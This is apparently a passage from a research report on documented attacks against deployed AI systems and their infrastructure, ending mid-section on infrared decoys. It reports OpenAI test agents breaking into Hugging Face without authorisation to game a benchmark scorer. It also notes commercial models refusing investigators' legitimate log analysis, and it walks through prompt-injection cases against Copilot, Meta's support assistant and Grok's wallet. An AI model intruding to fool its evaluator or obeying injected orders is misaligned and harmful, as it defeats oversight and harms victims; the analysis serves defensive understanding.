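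Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's email and files, so a successful attack on it can expose both. In *SearchLeak* (2026), Taler describes how his team at the security company Varonis combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws. If an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, an attacker could steal emails, meeting details, company files and login codes. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reported on 16 June that Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability.

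The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the SearchLeak flaw critical on its own scale but 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on the industry's usual scale. The second score is lower partly because the victim has to click a link. That requirement is a weak protection in a large company, where an attacker can send the link to thousands of people. The accounts of SearchLeak describe what Varonis could do with it and identify no real victims.

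In August Varonis disclosed another one-click attack on Copilot. The researchers had repeatedly asked Copilot why it couldn't run a command automatically, and its explanations revealed an undocumented feature that let them do so. Notebookcheck reports that the flaw affected the consumer version and that Microsoft fixed it on 18 August. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* also finds no sign that the business version, 365 Copilot, was vulnerable. But Ars Technica describes an attack on 365 Copilot that week, and OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists both versions. Notebookcheck and Expert Insights give more detail and are probably right about this flaw, though the SearchLeak finding shows that the business version had other flaws.

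Security companies made most of these discoveries and benefit from the publicity. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none, because users would notice little or nothing during these attacks. In other cases, thieves have succeeded by deceiving deployed assistants, so real attackers have already thought of this approach.

### The break-in at McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 as an assistant for its own staff. More than 43,000 people could use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and discuss work for clients. On 28 February 2026 a security start-up called CodeWall got into Lilli's database without having to deceive the model.

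In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall says that its AI agent broke into the platform, Lilli, without a password or human help. The agent found technical documentation on the open internet that listed over 200 addresses to which other software could send requests. Of these, 22 required no login, and one of those had an SQL injection flaw. The programmers had protected the contents of each field in a request but not the names of the fields, a mistake that standard scanning tools can miss. Within two hours, CodeWall says, the agent could read and change the whole production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that this had cost $20 in fees for the AI model.

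CodeWall says it could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files. It also found 95 configurations with Lilli's system prompts and model settings. The prompts were in the same database, and the flaw let an intruder change records as well as read them. An intruder could therefore have rewritten the assistant's instructions for every consultant at once, for example to distort financial advice or put confidential information into its answers. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any prompts.

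Editing the system prompt would have been more reliable than prompt injection. An instruction hidden in an email competes with the system prompt, which developers train the model to follow. An attacker who can edit the system prompt benefits from that training and needs no special knowledge of machine learning. Lilli thus illustrates Smith and Ingram's view that ordinary cyberattacks are often more practical.

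How much data CodeWall obtained is less clear. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considers the flaw credible but says CodeWall does not clearly distinguish between the data it could have reached, the data it opened and the data it took. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its totals may be records the agent retrieved or merely counts of rows in the database. Kiledjian also doubts the claim that a changed prompt would leave no trace, since that depends on what the database logs.

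Later retellings made the claims stronger. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) says that the agent "accessed" the messages and files, and describes the 95 configurations as 95 system prompts. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, CodeWall's only claim about the files is that it reached a list of their names. A person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk".

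CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the break-in sound impressive, because it sells automated security testing and its article ends by inviting companies to become customers. Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. CodeWall presents the agent's choice of McKinsey as a sign of the future, but Price told The Stack that he had asked a model for high-profile organisations with public rules for reporting security flaws. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in how the break-in is described, because it sells advice on AI.

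Accounts also differ on whether the test was authorised. Price believes McKinsey's disclosure policy amounted to explicit authorisation, and DHInsights treats the test as part of the firm's programme for outside researchers. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed whether the programme covered Lilli's production database. Either way, CodeWall was a researcher that reported what it found, so the case is not an attack in the wild.

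CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaw on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected addresses the next day. CodeWall published its article on 9 March; Price says McKinsey's team read and amended it before publication. On 11 March McKinsey (2026) announced that an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

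That finding doesn't contradict everything CodeWall says. The agent could have read employees' details or system prompts without opening any client information, and McKinsey didn't mention either in its statement. The statement also may not rule out earlier intruders. Lilli had been in use for over two years, and investigators can find evidence of an earlier intruder only if the system kept adequate records of who opened what. McKinsey hasn't said how far back its records go.

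## Recorded attacks that deceived deployed AI models

CodeWall reported the flaw in Lilli to the system's owner. In spring 2026 other people found a flaw in an AI assistant that Meta used for customer support and exploited it to take over Instagram accounts.

### The theft of Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant

Meta introduced its AI support assistant in March 2026 for Facebook and Instagram users, including people locked out of their accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the thefts, notes that the assistant could reset passwords as well as give advice. Meta had promoted its support AI as a protection against theft. In a March blog post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company said AI could recognise a takeover from a combination of a new location, a changed password and an edited profile.

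The Indian Express (2026) describes the method, based on videos that the hackers shared. The attacker opened a chat, gave the target account's username and asked the assistant to attach a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a verification code to the new address and, once the attacker typed the code into the chat, offered to reset the password. The code proved only that the attacker could read email sent to the new address. Attackers also disguised their location to appear near the account's owner.

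Some attackers wanted publicity and posted pro-Iranian messages from the account of the Obama White House, dormant since 2017, and from that of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. The posts appeared after instructions for the attack had begun to circulate on Telegram, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity. Other attackers wanted money. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that attackers sought short usernames, which criminals resell. SecurityWeek mentions reports that thieves sold many of the prominent accounts.

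Meta explained the flaw in letters to state authorities. In one of them, *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, a company lawyer wrote that Meta had discovered the flaw on 31 May. Because of a bug in "a separate code path", the system did not properly check the email address given in the chat against the one on file, so it sent password reset links to strangers. A stranger could then log in unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

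The attacks had probably been going on for more than six weeks by then. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, found a starting date of about 17 April in the notice Meta filed in Maine. The notice lists 20,225 people as affected.

Meta calls its count an upper bound. It covers users without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some of these users may have reset their own passwords, using the tool as Meta intended. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports higher figures. Internal Meta documents seen by The New York Times list about 34,000 affected accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000. The other 14,000 may include accounts that two-factor authentication protected, though the article doesn't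 explain the difference.

The documents also record that attackers changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. This is the most reliable count of stolen accounts, because an owner who has just recovered an account has little reason to rename it. The true number is therefore probably between 3,500 and about 20,000. Meta doesn't know what the intruders read, but they could have opened private messages and seen phone numbers and dates of birth.

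This case reaches the highest of the four levels of evidence, an established effect, at least for how the attackers got in. eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account* reports that TechCrunch checked the public inbox shown in one of the hackers' videos and confirmed that the code had arrived. Meta then confirmed the flaw to the authorities. The videos alone would have been weak evidence, because people who trade in stolen accounts have reason to exaggerate. The account of the cause comes from Meta, the company responsible, and no outside investigator appears to have published a check of it.

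### Prompt injection or a missing identity check

The Indian Express and a researcher at the security company Sophos, quoted by the AI vendor Arthur, call the attack prompt injection. Both use the term broadly, for manipulating a chatbot into doing something harmful. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, wrote in *1st June 2026* (Willison, 2026) that the attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection. He criticised Meta for letting a chatbot take a user through the whole recovery process.

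The strict definition supports Willison's view. The user typed a request into a chat meant for such requests, and nobody hid an instruction in an email or a web page. The request was dishonest because the account belonged to someone else, but a person could tell the same lie to a human clerk.

If Meta's account is right, the missing identity check caused the thefts. An ordinary web form that asked for a username and an email address would have sent the same reset links if it had the same bug behind it. If Meta had kept the assistant but repaired the check, the system would not have sent the links, even if an attacker had deceived the model.

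However, Meta has not published the assistant's instructions. If those instructions required the model to confirm that users owned their accounts, and the attackers' wording got around that rule, the attack was also a direct prompt injection. Meta's statement that the tool "functioned as intended" is evidence against this, but the company had a commercial reason to defend the model. Isaac and Tan report that in the same weeks Meta was introducing a similar "business agent" for other companies to use with their customers.

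The Indian Express also reports a third description, from a cybersecurity blog, which called the assistant a "confused deputy". This is an old term for a program that has more authority than the person using it and lets that person misuse it. The term fits well because the assistant could change any user's recovery details and did so for people who had no right to change them. It applies equally well to language models and ordinary code.

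The case therefore suggests that the software around a model can be easy to get through. It is much weaker evidence that models are easy to fool, even though attackers fooled this one. Anyone could carry out the attack by typing a polite request, which makes it easier than almost anything the laboratory researchers tried.

Criminals stole Instagram usernames long before Meta had an AI assistant, sometimes with human help. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2018 that the phone company T-Mobile was investigating a shop employee over the theft of a customer's three-letter username. He had allegedly changed the customer's phone account without permission. A dishonest employee can do this to only a few customers before someone notices, while Meta's assistant could help thousands of attackers at once. The assistant also left some victims without help, and users told 404 Media that they had no way to take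 their problem to a person.

Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled outstanding reset links and made affected users prove their identity again. It promised to repair the check before bringing the tool back. According to the internal documents, staff agreed to pause only one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and to leave all other products on. Meta had a reason to keep automated support. It told The New York Times that its agents had raised the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts by 30% the year before. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a later Swedish article, reports that Meta plans to offer the same function in more countries.

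### The theft from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026 someone took three billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet belonging to Grok's account on X. The attacker did not need a password or the wallet's private key, the secret number that normally authorises a payment.

Grok's wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot, Bankrbot, trades and transfers cryptocurrency when users ask it to in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. But Grok posts replies to anyone who mentions it, and strangers can influence what those replies contain.

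CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account of the attack. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly gave it wider powers to transfer funds. The attacker then posted a message containing a payment order in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply that mentioned Bankrbot, which treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker.

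BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had given Grok's wallet the membership token. If so, he planned the theft in two steps, the first of which looked like a gift. A wallet normally accepts whatever anyone sends it, so Bankr's design let a stranger increase the powers of someone else's account.

Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000, depending on the price used for the tokens. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said 80% of the funds had since come back, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 missing.

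According to CryptoSlate, the attacker reportedly kept some of the money as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group representing DRB's holders called it theft and said that the attacker had offered to return the money only after the community obtained his personal details. The group's version is more plausible. A researcher demonstrating the flaw could have transferred a few tokens and kept his account open, but the attacker took three billion, sold them and deleted his X profile within minutes.

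#### Which model the attacker deceived

Bankr described the attack as a prompt injection that "got grok to issue a transfer instruction". This puts most of the blame on Grok, another company's product. But Grok translated a Morse code message at a user's request, which is harmless in almost any other setting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* adds that the attacker allegedly asked Grok to pass the message on to Bankrbot. A more cautious model might have refused that part, but only if it had information that a bot was reading its replies and could spend money.

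Bankrbot had the more serious flaw. It treated any command from Grok's account as the owner's, although the words came from a stranger. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The developers lost this protection when they rewrote the bot and added a stronger version after the theft.

As with Meta, a check outside the model would have prevented the loss. With a payment limit or a list of approved recipients, Bankrbot would have blocked the transfer however the order reached it. The Morse code may have helped the attacker get past a filter, but nobody has shown that he needed it. Even if Grok had flagged Morse code as suspicious, an attacker could have tried another encoding.

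Bankr offers some controls of this kind, including a switch that stops the bot from acting on replies on X, but an owner has to turn them on. 0xDeployer said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, so apparently nobody was responsible for setting its limits.

#### How well the facts are known

The evidence is strongest for the transfer, which took place on Base, a public blockchain where anyone can look up the amount and the receiving address. The evidence for how the attacker caused it is weaker. He deleted the original post, and CryptoSlate couldn't examine it, so the account of the Morse code relies on other people's posts. The AI Incident Database repeats the story with "reportedly" in nearly every sentence and cites two published reports, one from Dexerto, an entertainment news site, and one from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems.

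Bankr's statement supports the main claim that an order in Grok's reply triggered the payment. Bankr was well placed to know this because its own bot received the order. This is enough to establish that a real-world attack succeeded and how it generally worked. The details of the message and the origin of the membership token remain uncertain.

Large losses from AI-controlled wallets don't always involve an attack. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses the Grok theft alongside the case of Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency. A stranger asked it for about $320 worth of another currency, and the agent sent him all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. That is more than twice the highest estimate of the loss in the Grok case. The operator reported the transfer as an error, and nothing suggests that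 the stranger tried to get more than he had asked for.

The paper proposes a rule that would cover both cases. An agent's operator registers a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients in advance, and a program checks the record of each payment against them. The program doesn't have to establish whether somebody deceived the agent, which helps insurers because intent is hard to prove. But records of broken spending limits would be a poor measure of how often attacks happen, because they wouldn't show which cases involved deception.

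### Older classifiers and poisoned chatbots

Criminals were evading trained models before any chatbot had control of money. The face recognition fraud that NIST describes and the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined are both real-world cases. The phishing evidence gives more detail about technique because the researchers could inspect the pages, but it can't show how many victims the pages reached.

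Published lists of such cases often include researchers' exercises. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) cites bypassed malware detectors as evidence that attacks occur on real systems. But its definition of an AI security incident also covers events that only potentially affect a system, and the paper acknowledges that this includes vulnerabilities and the results of authorised tests. A record of a bypassed detector therefore doesn't establish that a criminal was responsible. Researchers, for example, bypassed Cylance's detector.

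Bieringer and colleagues also cite the poisoning of a search engine. Search engines collect their material from the open web, so an attacker can influence one by publishing pages, without access to the company's computers. Developers of language models collect training text in much the same way, so the small number of documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments matters.

The most famous supposed case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. The attack was real, and it succeeded in that users got Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages and forced Microsoft to withdraw it within a day. The AI Incident Database holds 28 reports on the incident.

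It is less certain that the attackers poisoned Tay. Some users told it to repeat their words, and a chatbot can repeat a sentence without learning from it. Poisoning would also have changed how Tay answered people who had no part in the attack. Tay could have produced the same offensive posts by repeating users' words or by learning from them, so an investigator would need its logs and successive versions of its model to tell which happened.

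## Recorded attacks on the software, suppliers and owners of AI systems

The thieves who exploited Meta's assistant and Grok's wallet did so by sending text to a model. Many other intruders instead compromise the servers that run a model, the code it depends on or the company that distributes it. Some of them may not care that AI is involved.

Attackers target AI systems partly for their hardware. AI developers buy or rent expensive processors, which criminals can also use to mine cryptocurrency, that is, to perform calculations in return for new coins. Suppose that mining on rented processors earns $1 in coins for every $5 of rent. Anyone paying the rent would lose money, but an intruder keeps the $1 while the victim pays the $5.

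AI applications also store many credentials, the passwords and digital keys that one program uses to log in to another. A company's assistant may need one key for the model, another for the mail server and a third for the customer database. An intruder who copies all three can log in to each service without having to break into it. The data can be worth stealing too, as CodeWall's test of Lilli suggested. Developers in a hurry may also put a new AI tool on the internet without a login, which leaves it open to any intruder who finds it.

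### Stolen computing power on Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that AI developers use to spread large computing jobs over a cluster of machines. If a cluster is open to the internet without protection, a stranger can run code on it too.

MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public reference work on attackers' methods, dates the first known campaign against Ray from September 2023 to March 2024. The attackers targeted organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharmaceuticals and other sectors, using a flaw in Ray that gave them access to computing power and sensitive data. According to security researchers, this was the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads in the wild through flaws in the infrastructure.

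Ray's maker disputes that this is a flaw, because it never intended Ray for use outside a strictly controlled network. That position is defensible for software that runs behind other protections. But the maker has therefore issued no patch, so an administrator can install every update and still have an open cluster. Whoever sets up Ray has to protect it, and many people evidently didn't.

In early November 2025, researchers at the security company Oligo discovered a second campaign that used the same flaw, so the attacks had either resumed or never stopped. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the attackers turned clusters into a self-replicating botnet, a network of hijacked machines that hijacks others. Cyber Security News reports that the attackers, who used the name IronErn440, spread it through Ray's own features for distributing work. They used the clusters to mine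 cryptocurrency.

The number of Ray servers exposed to the internet had grown from thousands at the time of the first discovery to more than 230,000. Attackers could reach these servers but may have taken over far fewer. The increase may reflect wider use of Ray rather than more careless administrators.

Oligo discovered both campaigns and sells protection against such attacks. MITRE's entry adds little independent support, because it cites a single source for the dates and for the claim that this was the first case. Together, the two accounts are still reasonable evidence that real attackers used the flaw and of what they wanted from the second campaign, but they are much weaker evidence of the total damage.

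A cryptocurrency miner who takes over a Ray cluster has attacked an AI system in the sense used here, because he has entered part of it. He could also copy or alter any model or data on those machines. But he can profit from mining without doing either, and he has a good reason to leave the owner's work alone, since a broken model would prompt someone to investigate.

### Langflow and the catalogue of exploited flaws

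The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. CISA adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers are using it, so an entry is stronger evidence of attacks than a security company's announcement that it has found a weakness. Civilian federal agencies must deal with each listed flaw by a deadline.

Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications out of ready-made parts, had at least five entries in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog by August 2026. CISA added the first in May 2025 and the second in March 2026. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* explains how the two differ. Langflow's developers fixed the first flaw by requiring a login for the affected function. They could not do the same for the second, because that function serves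 applications that the owner has made public and has to work without a login. It should have run only what the owner had published, but it also accepted application data from visitors, including any code they had put in it.

The third entry followed in May 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes a failure to check properly where a request came from, which could let an attacker take over the whole system. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale. *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports a fourth entry in July.

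The fifth came in August. According to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026), an attacker without an account could combine several of Langflow's functions to run code. The flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, so an update that fixed an earlier flaw could leave this one open.

The entries show that attackers exploited Langflow, but very little about who they were or what they did. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a copy of the March record in another vulnerability database, gives a deadline of 8 April, two weeks after the date of the report. It lists the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, as unknown. The entries therefore reach the third of the four levels, evidence of use in the wild, but not the fourth.

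Five entries also can't be converted into a number of attacks, because one entry may represent a single break-in or thousands. A run of entries for one product may mean that its code is poor, that it has become popular, or that each discovery led people to look for similar flaws in nearby code.

The entries also don't show that the attackers were looking for AI. CISA added the July flaw together with flaws in Adobe ColdFusion and two add-ons for Joomla, which are long-established tools for running websites. In August it added a Langflow flaw together with flaws in a program for managing other people's computers and a common web server. An attacker who scans the internet for anything with a known flaw would find all of these in the same way, and might discover only afterwards that one of the servers held the keys to a company's language models.

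### Malicious code in LiteLLM

An attacker who compromises a software supplier can reach many organisations at once, whereas an attack on an exposed server reaches only one. This is because programmers build software largely from packages that other people have written, which they download from public registries such as PyPI, the main registry for Python, which is the usual programming language for AI. Automatic systems often download the packages again each time a company builds a new version of its software. Anyone who can publish under a trusted package's name can therefore get code onto its users' machines.

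On 24 March 2026, attackers calling themselves TeamPCP published two versions of LiteLLM containing malicious code. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers obtained the password or key for publishing LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source program from the company Aqua that checks software for security flaws. TeamPCP had compromised Trivy on 19 March, and LiteLLM's maintainers ran it automatically whenever they built a new version.

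A security scanner is both useful and a valuable target because it runs inside the build process and can examine everything there, including any credentials used to publish packages. An attacker who compromises the scanner can take those credentials, so LiteLLM's maintainers could have lost control of their package even if their own code had no flaws.

VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise* reports that Berri AI, the company that maintains LiteLLM, confirmed the compromise and traced it to Trivy. The malicious code searched for login keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and files where developers commonly store passwords. It also contained tools for spreading to a company's other servers and for persisting after installation. LiteLLM was a good target for credential theft because a program that uses several companies' models normally needs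 a key for each.

Credentials stolen in one attack could be used in the next. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign that began with Trivy and continued with a worm, or self-spreading program, on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. The attackers then reached tools from the security company Checkmarx. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* dates the Checkmarx compromise to 23 March, one day before LiteLLM's. Two malicious versions of the telnyx package appeared on 27 March.

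The malicious LiteLLM versions were online for about three hours before PyPI quarantined the package. Snyk puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at roughly 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 425,000 in three hours. The number of victims was probably much lower, because programs set to install a particular older version would not have received the malicious code, and one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times. But a single download can expose the credentials for a large company's cloud services.

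The attackers compromised Berri AI, Aqua and Checkmarx and used them to reach other victims. In *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, BoostSecurity Labs mentioned a growing list of further victims reached through earlier ones, and expected more to come forward. Deleting the package did not fully protect LiteLLM users, because the attackers could keep using any keys they had already copied. The security company Sonatype advised anyone who had run the malicious versions to replace every credential that might be exposed and to look for anything the attackers had left behind. It thought rebuilding the affected systems would be safest in many cases.

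The evidence that one group was responsible is fairly good. The attackers wrote "teampcp owns BerriAI" in the description of a code repository, and BoostSecurity Labs matches this to a similar taunt during the Trivy attack. Anyone could imitate a taunt, but the attackers also used Trivy's stolen credentials, which an unrelated group is less likely to have had.

It is less clear that TeamPCP chose LiteLLM because of its connection to AI. Most of the other targets were general programming and security tools. The attackers may have used whatever credentials they got by compromising Trivy, a popular scanner. In that case, LiteLLM's users were exposed mainly because its maintainers had used Trivy.

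### Files that contain more than a model

AI developers also download finished models and datasets. The best-known host for both is the company Hugging Face. A download may include a short program that loads the model, so a user who expects only a file of numbers may also run a stranger's code.

In 2026 researchers at the security company HiddenLayer discovered a fake version of a small OpenAI model on Hugging Face. Its loading program installed software that stole information from Windows computers. The familiar name gave people a reason to run the file, so the attackers didn't have to break into Hugging Face or OpenAI. Users could have checked who had published the fake model, but that check wouldn't have helped the people who installed the malicious LiteLLM, because they got it from the correct page under the correct name.

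Attackers can use a dataset against the company that hosts it as well as the people who download it. Hugging Face's servers automatically open uploaded datasets to process them, and in July 2026 intruders exploited this to get into the company's systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attackers were AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing, and they had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the intruder as an autonomous system of unknown origin. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

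#### What the agents reached

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's later technical account. The agents exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets. The first let them read a server's files, including passwords and keys, and the second let them run their own code on the server. From there they moved into the company's cloud services, its internal network and the system that stores its source code.

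According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had announced much less in July, when it mentioned "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, but it said then that its assessment was incomplete.

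The effect on customers was small. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with OpenAI's tests, and read some technical records of searches. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public model or dataset, and verified that its published software was clean. If they had altered a popular model, everyone who downloaded it would have been exposed, much as LiteLLM's users were.

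Hugging Face deserves only part of the credit for the limited damage. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the company's technical account, as saying that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a trial mode, which simulates the result without carrying it out. An intruder who wanted to destroy something could have left the trial mode off.

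The agents worked from a computer outside Hugging Face, on which a customer of the cloud company Modal had left a service open to the public without protection. Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. OpenAI found that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read information in the other two.

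#### How Hugging Face found them

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, most of which are harmless. The company says it detected the intrusion because this system connected several alerts. Investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions from the intrusion, which ran from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, an average of one action every 22 seconds.

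Most of these actions failed. A human attacker who failed thousands of times would probably give up or run out of time, but the agents could replace a failed approach almost at once. The failures also left traces, which gave Hugging Face more chances to notice the attack. The agents spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend, which suggests that weekend cover was a weakness. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

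The investigators tried to use commercial language models to analyse the attack log, but the models refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days.

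Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents. Agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

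#### What the August reports established

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared board and that 700 had taken part in the attack. One agent found credentials for Hugging Face and designed a malicious dataset. Within hours, hundreds of others were using the same method.

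METR and Redwood also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers to tasks they had not properly solved. The test, ExploitGym, required agents to exploit software flaws and submit a secret piece of text as proof, but these agents could already produce the text for any task without solving it. Hugging Face had inferred instead that the agents broke in to steal the solutions, and OpenAI's first announcement gave the same reason.

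METR and Redwood had better evidence on this point than Hugging Face. They could read about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from commands and files. But a model's written reasoning is not a perfectly reliable guide to why it acts, and OpenAI supplied the transcripts and chose the period they covered. OpenAI also left the instructions it had given the agents out of its own report.

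None of this casts much doubt on the intrusion itself. Hugging Face reconstructed it from its own records and from logs recovered from the computer the agents had used, and OpenAI's findings agree on the main facts. The case clearly qualifies as an established effect, and far more detail has been published about it than about the attacks on Ray or Langflow.

It is debatable whether this was an attack by a real adversary. On his blog, Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of the laboratory. OpenAI says that the agents' behaviour was unintended, and nobody appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. But the agents pursued the company for days without authorisation, and it had to respond as it would to any other intruder.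 It makes sense to count this as an attack on a system in use, but not as evidence that criminals or governments are targeting AI companies.

The agents also had advantages an ordinary criminal would lack. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and it gave some of them far more computation than its customers can get. This may explain how they got through so many of Hugging Face's defences. Their first step, though, was to upload a dataset, which any registered user of the site can do.

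## Recorded attacks on military AI and the equipment around it

Reports of attacks on military systems contain far less detail than the accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion. Journalists usually have to rely on satellite pictures and unnamed officials. None of the cases below shows that an adversary compromised a trained model in a weapon, and the case closest to evasion involved car tyres.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

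In late August 2023, satellite images showed coverings on Russian bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, and sharper images later showed that they were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres along the top of the fuselage. Some of the Tu-95s also had tyres on their wings.

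Ukraine had just adapted the Neptune, an anti-ship missile, to hit targets on land. It first used the new version on 23 August, against an air defence system in Crimea. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that the missile flies to a set location by satellite navigation, then uses an infrared camera to look for a target that matches an image stored before launch. Missiles of this kind generally abort the attack if they find no match.

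A simplified example shows how tyres could prevent a match. Suppose the missile's software compares the stored image with the camera's view pixel by pixel, subtracts the share of pixels that disagree from the share that agree, and locks on if the result is at least 0.7. A bare bomber that agrees with the stored image on 95% of pixels scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If tyres make another 15% of the pixels disagree, the score falls to 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6 and the missile doesn't lock on. The tyres only have to break up the aircraft's outline in infrared, so the ground crew needs no knowledge of the software.

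The timing supports this explanation. Crude Ukrainian drones had attacked the base repeatedly before then, but the Russians had not put out any tyres. Earlier, at about the time Ukraine began to use Storm Shadow, a donated missile that also matches images, Russia had also repainted Black Sea Fleet warships in a way that seemed designed to break up their outlines.

But the early land-attack Neptune reportedly had a range of only about 250 miles. To reach Engels-2, it would have needed more fuel and a smaller warhead. Ukraine's allies did not let it fire Storm Shadow at targets in Russia. So in August 2023 the bombers probably faced no immediate threat from a missile that the tyres could confuse. The Russians may have prepared early, since tyres cost very little.

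Some observers suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft physically against drones. The War Zone points out that tyres would also feed any fire that a small drone started. Crews also have to take them off before every flight and put them back afterwards. Both explanations could be true, because a base commander worried about drones and missiles could have hoped that the tyres would help against either.

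#### The American explanation

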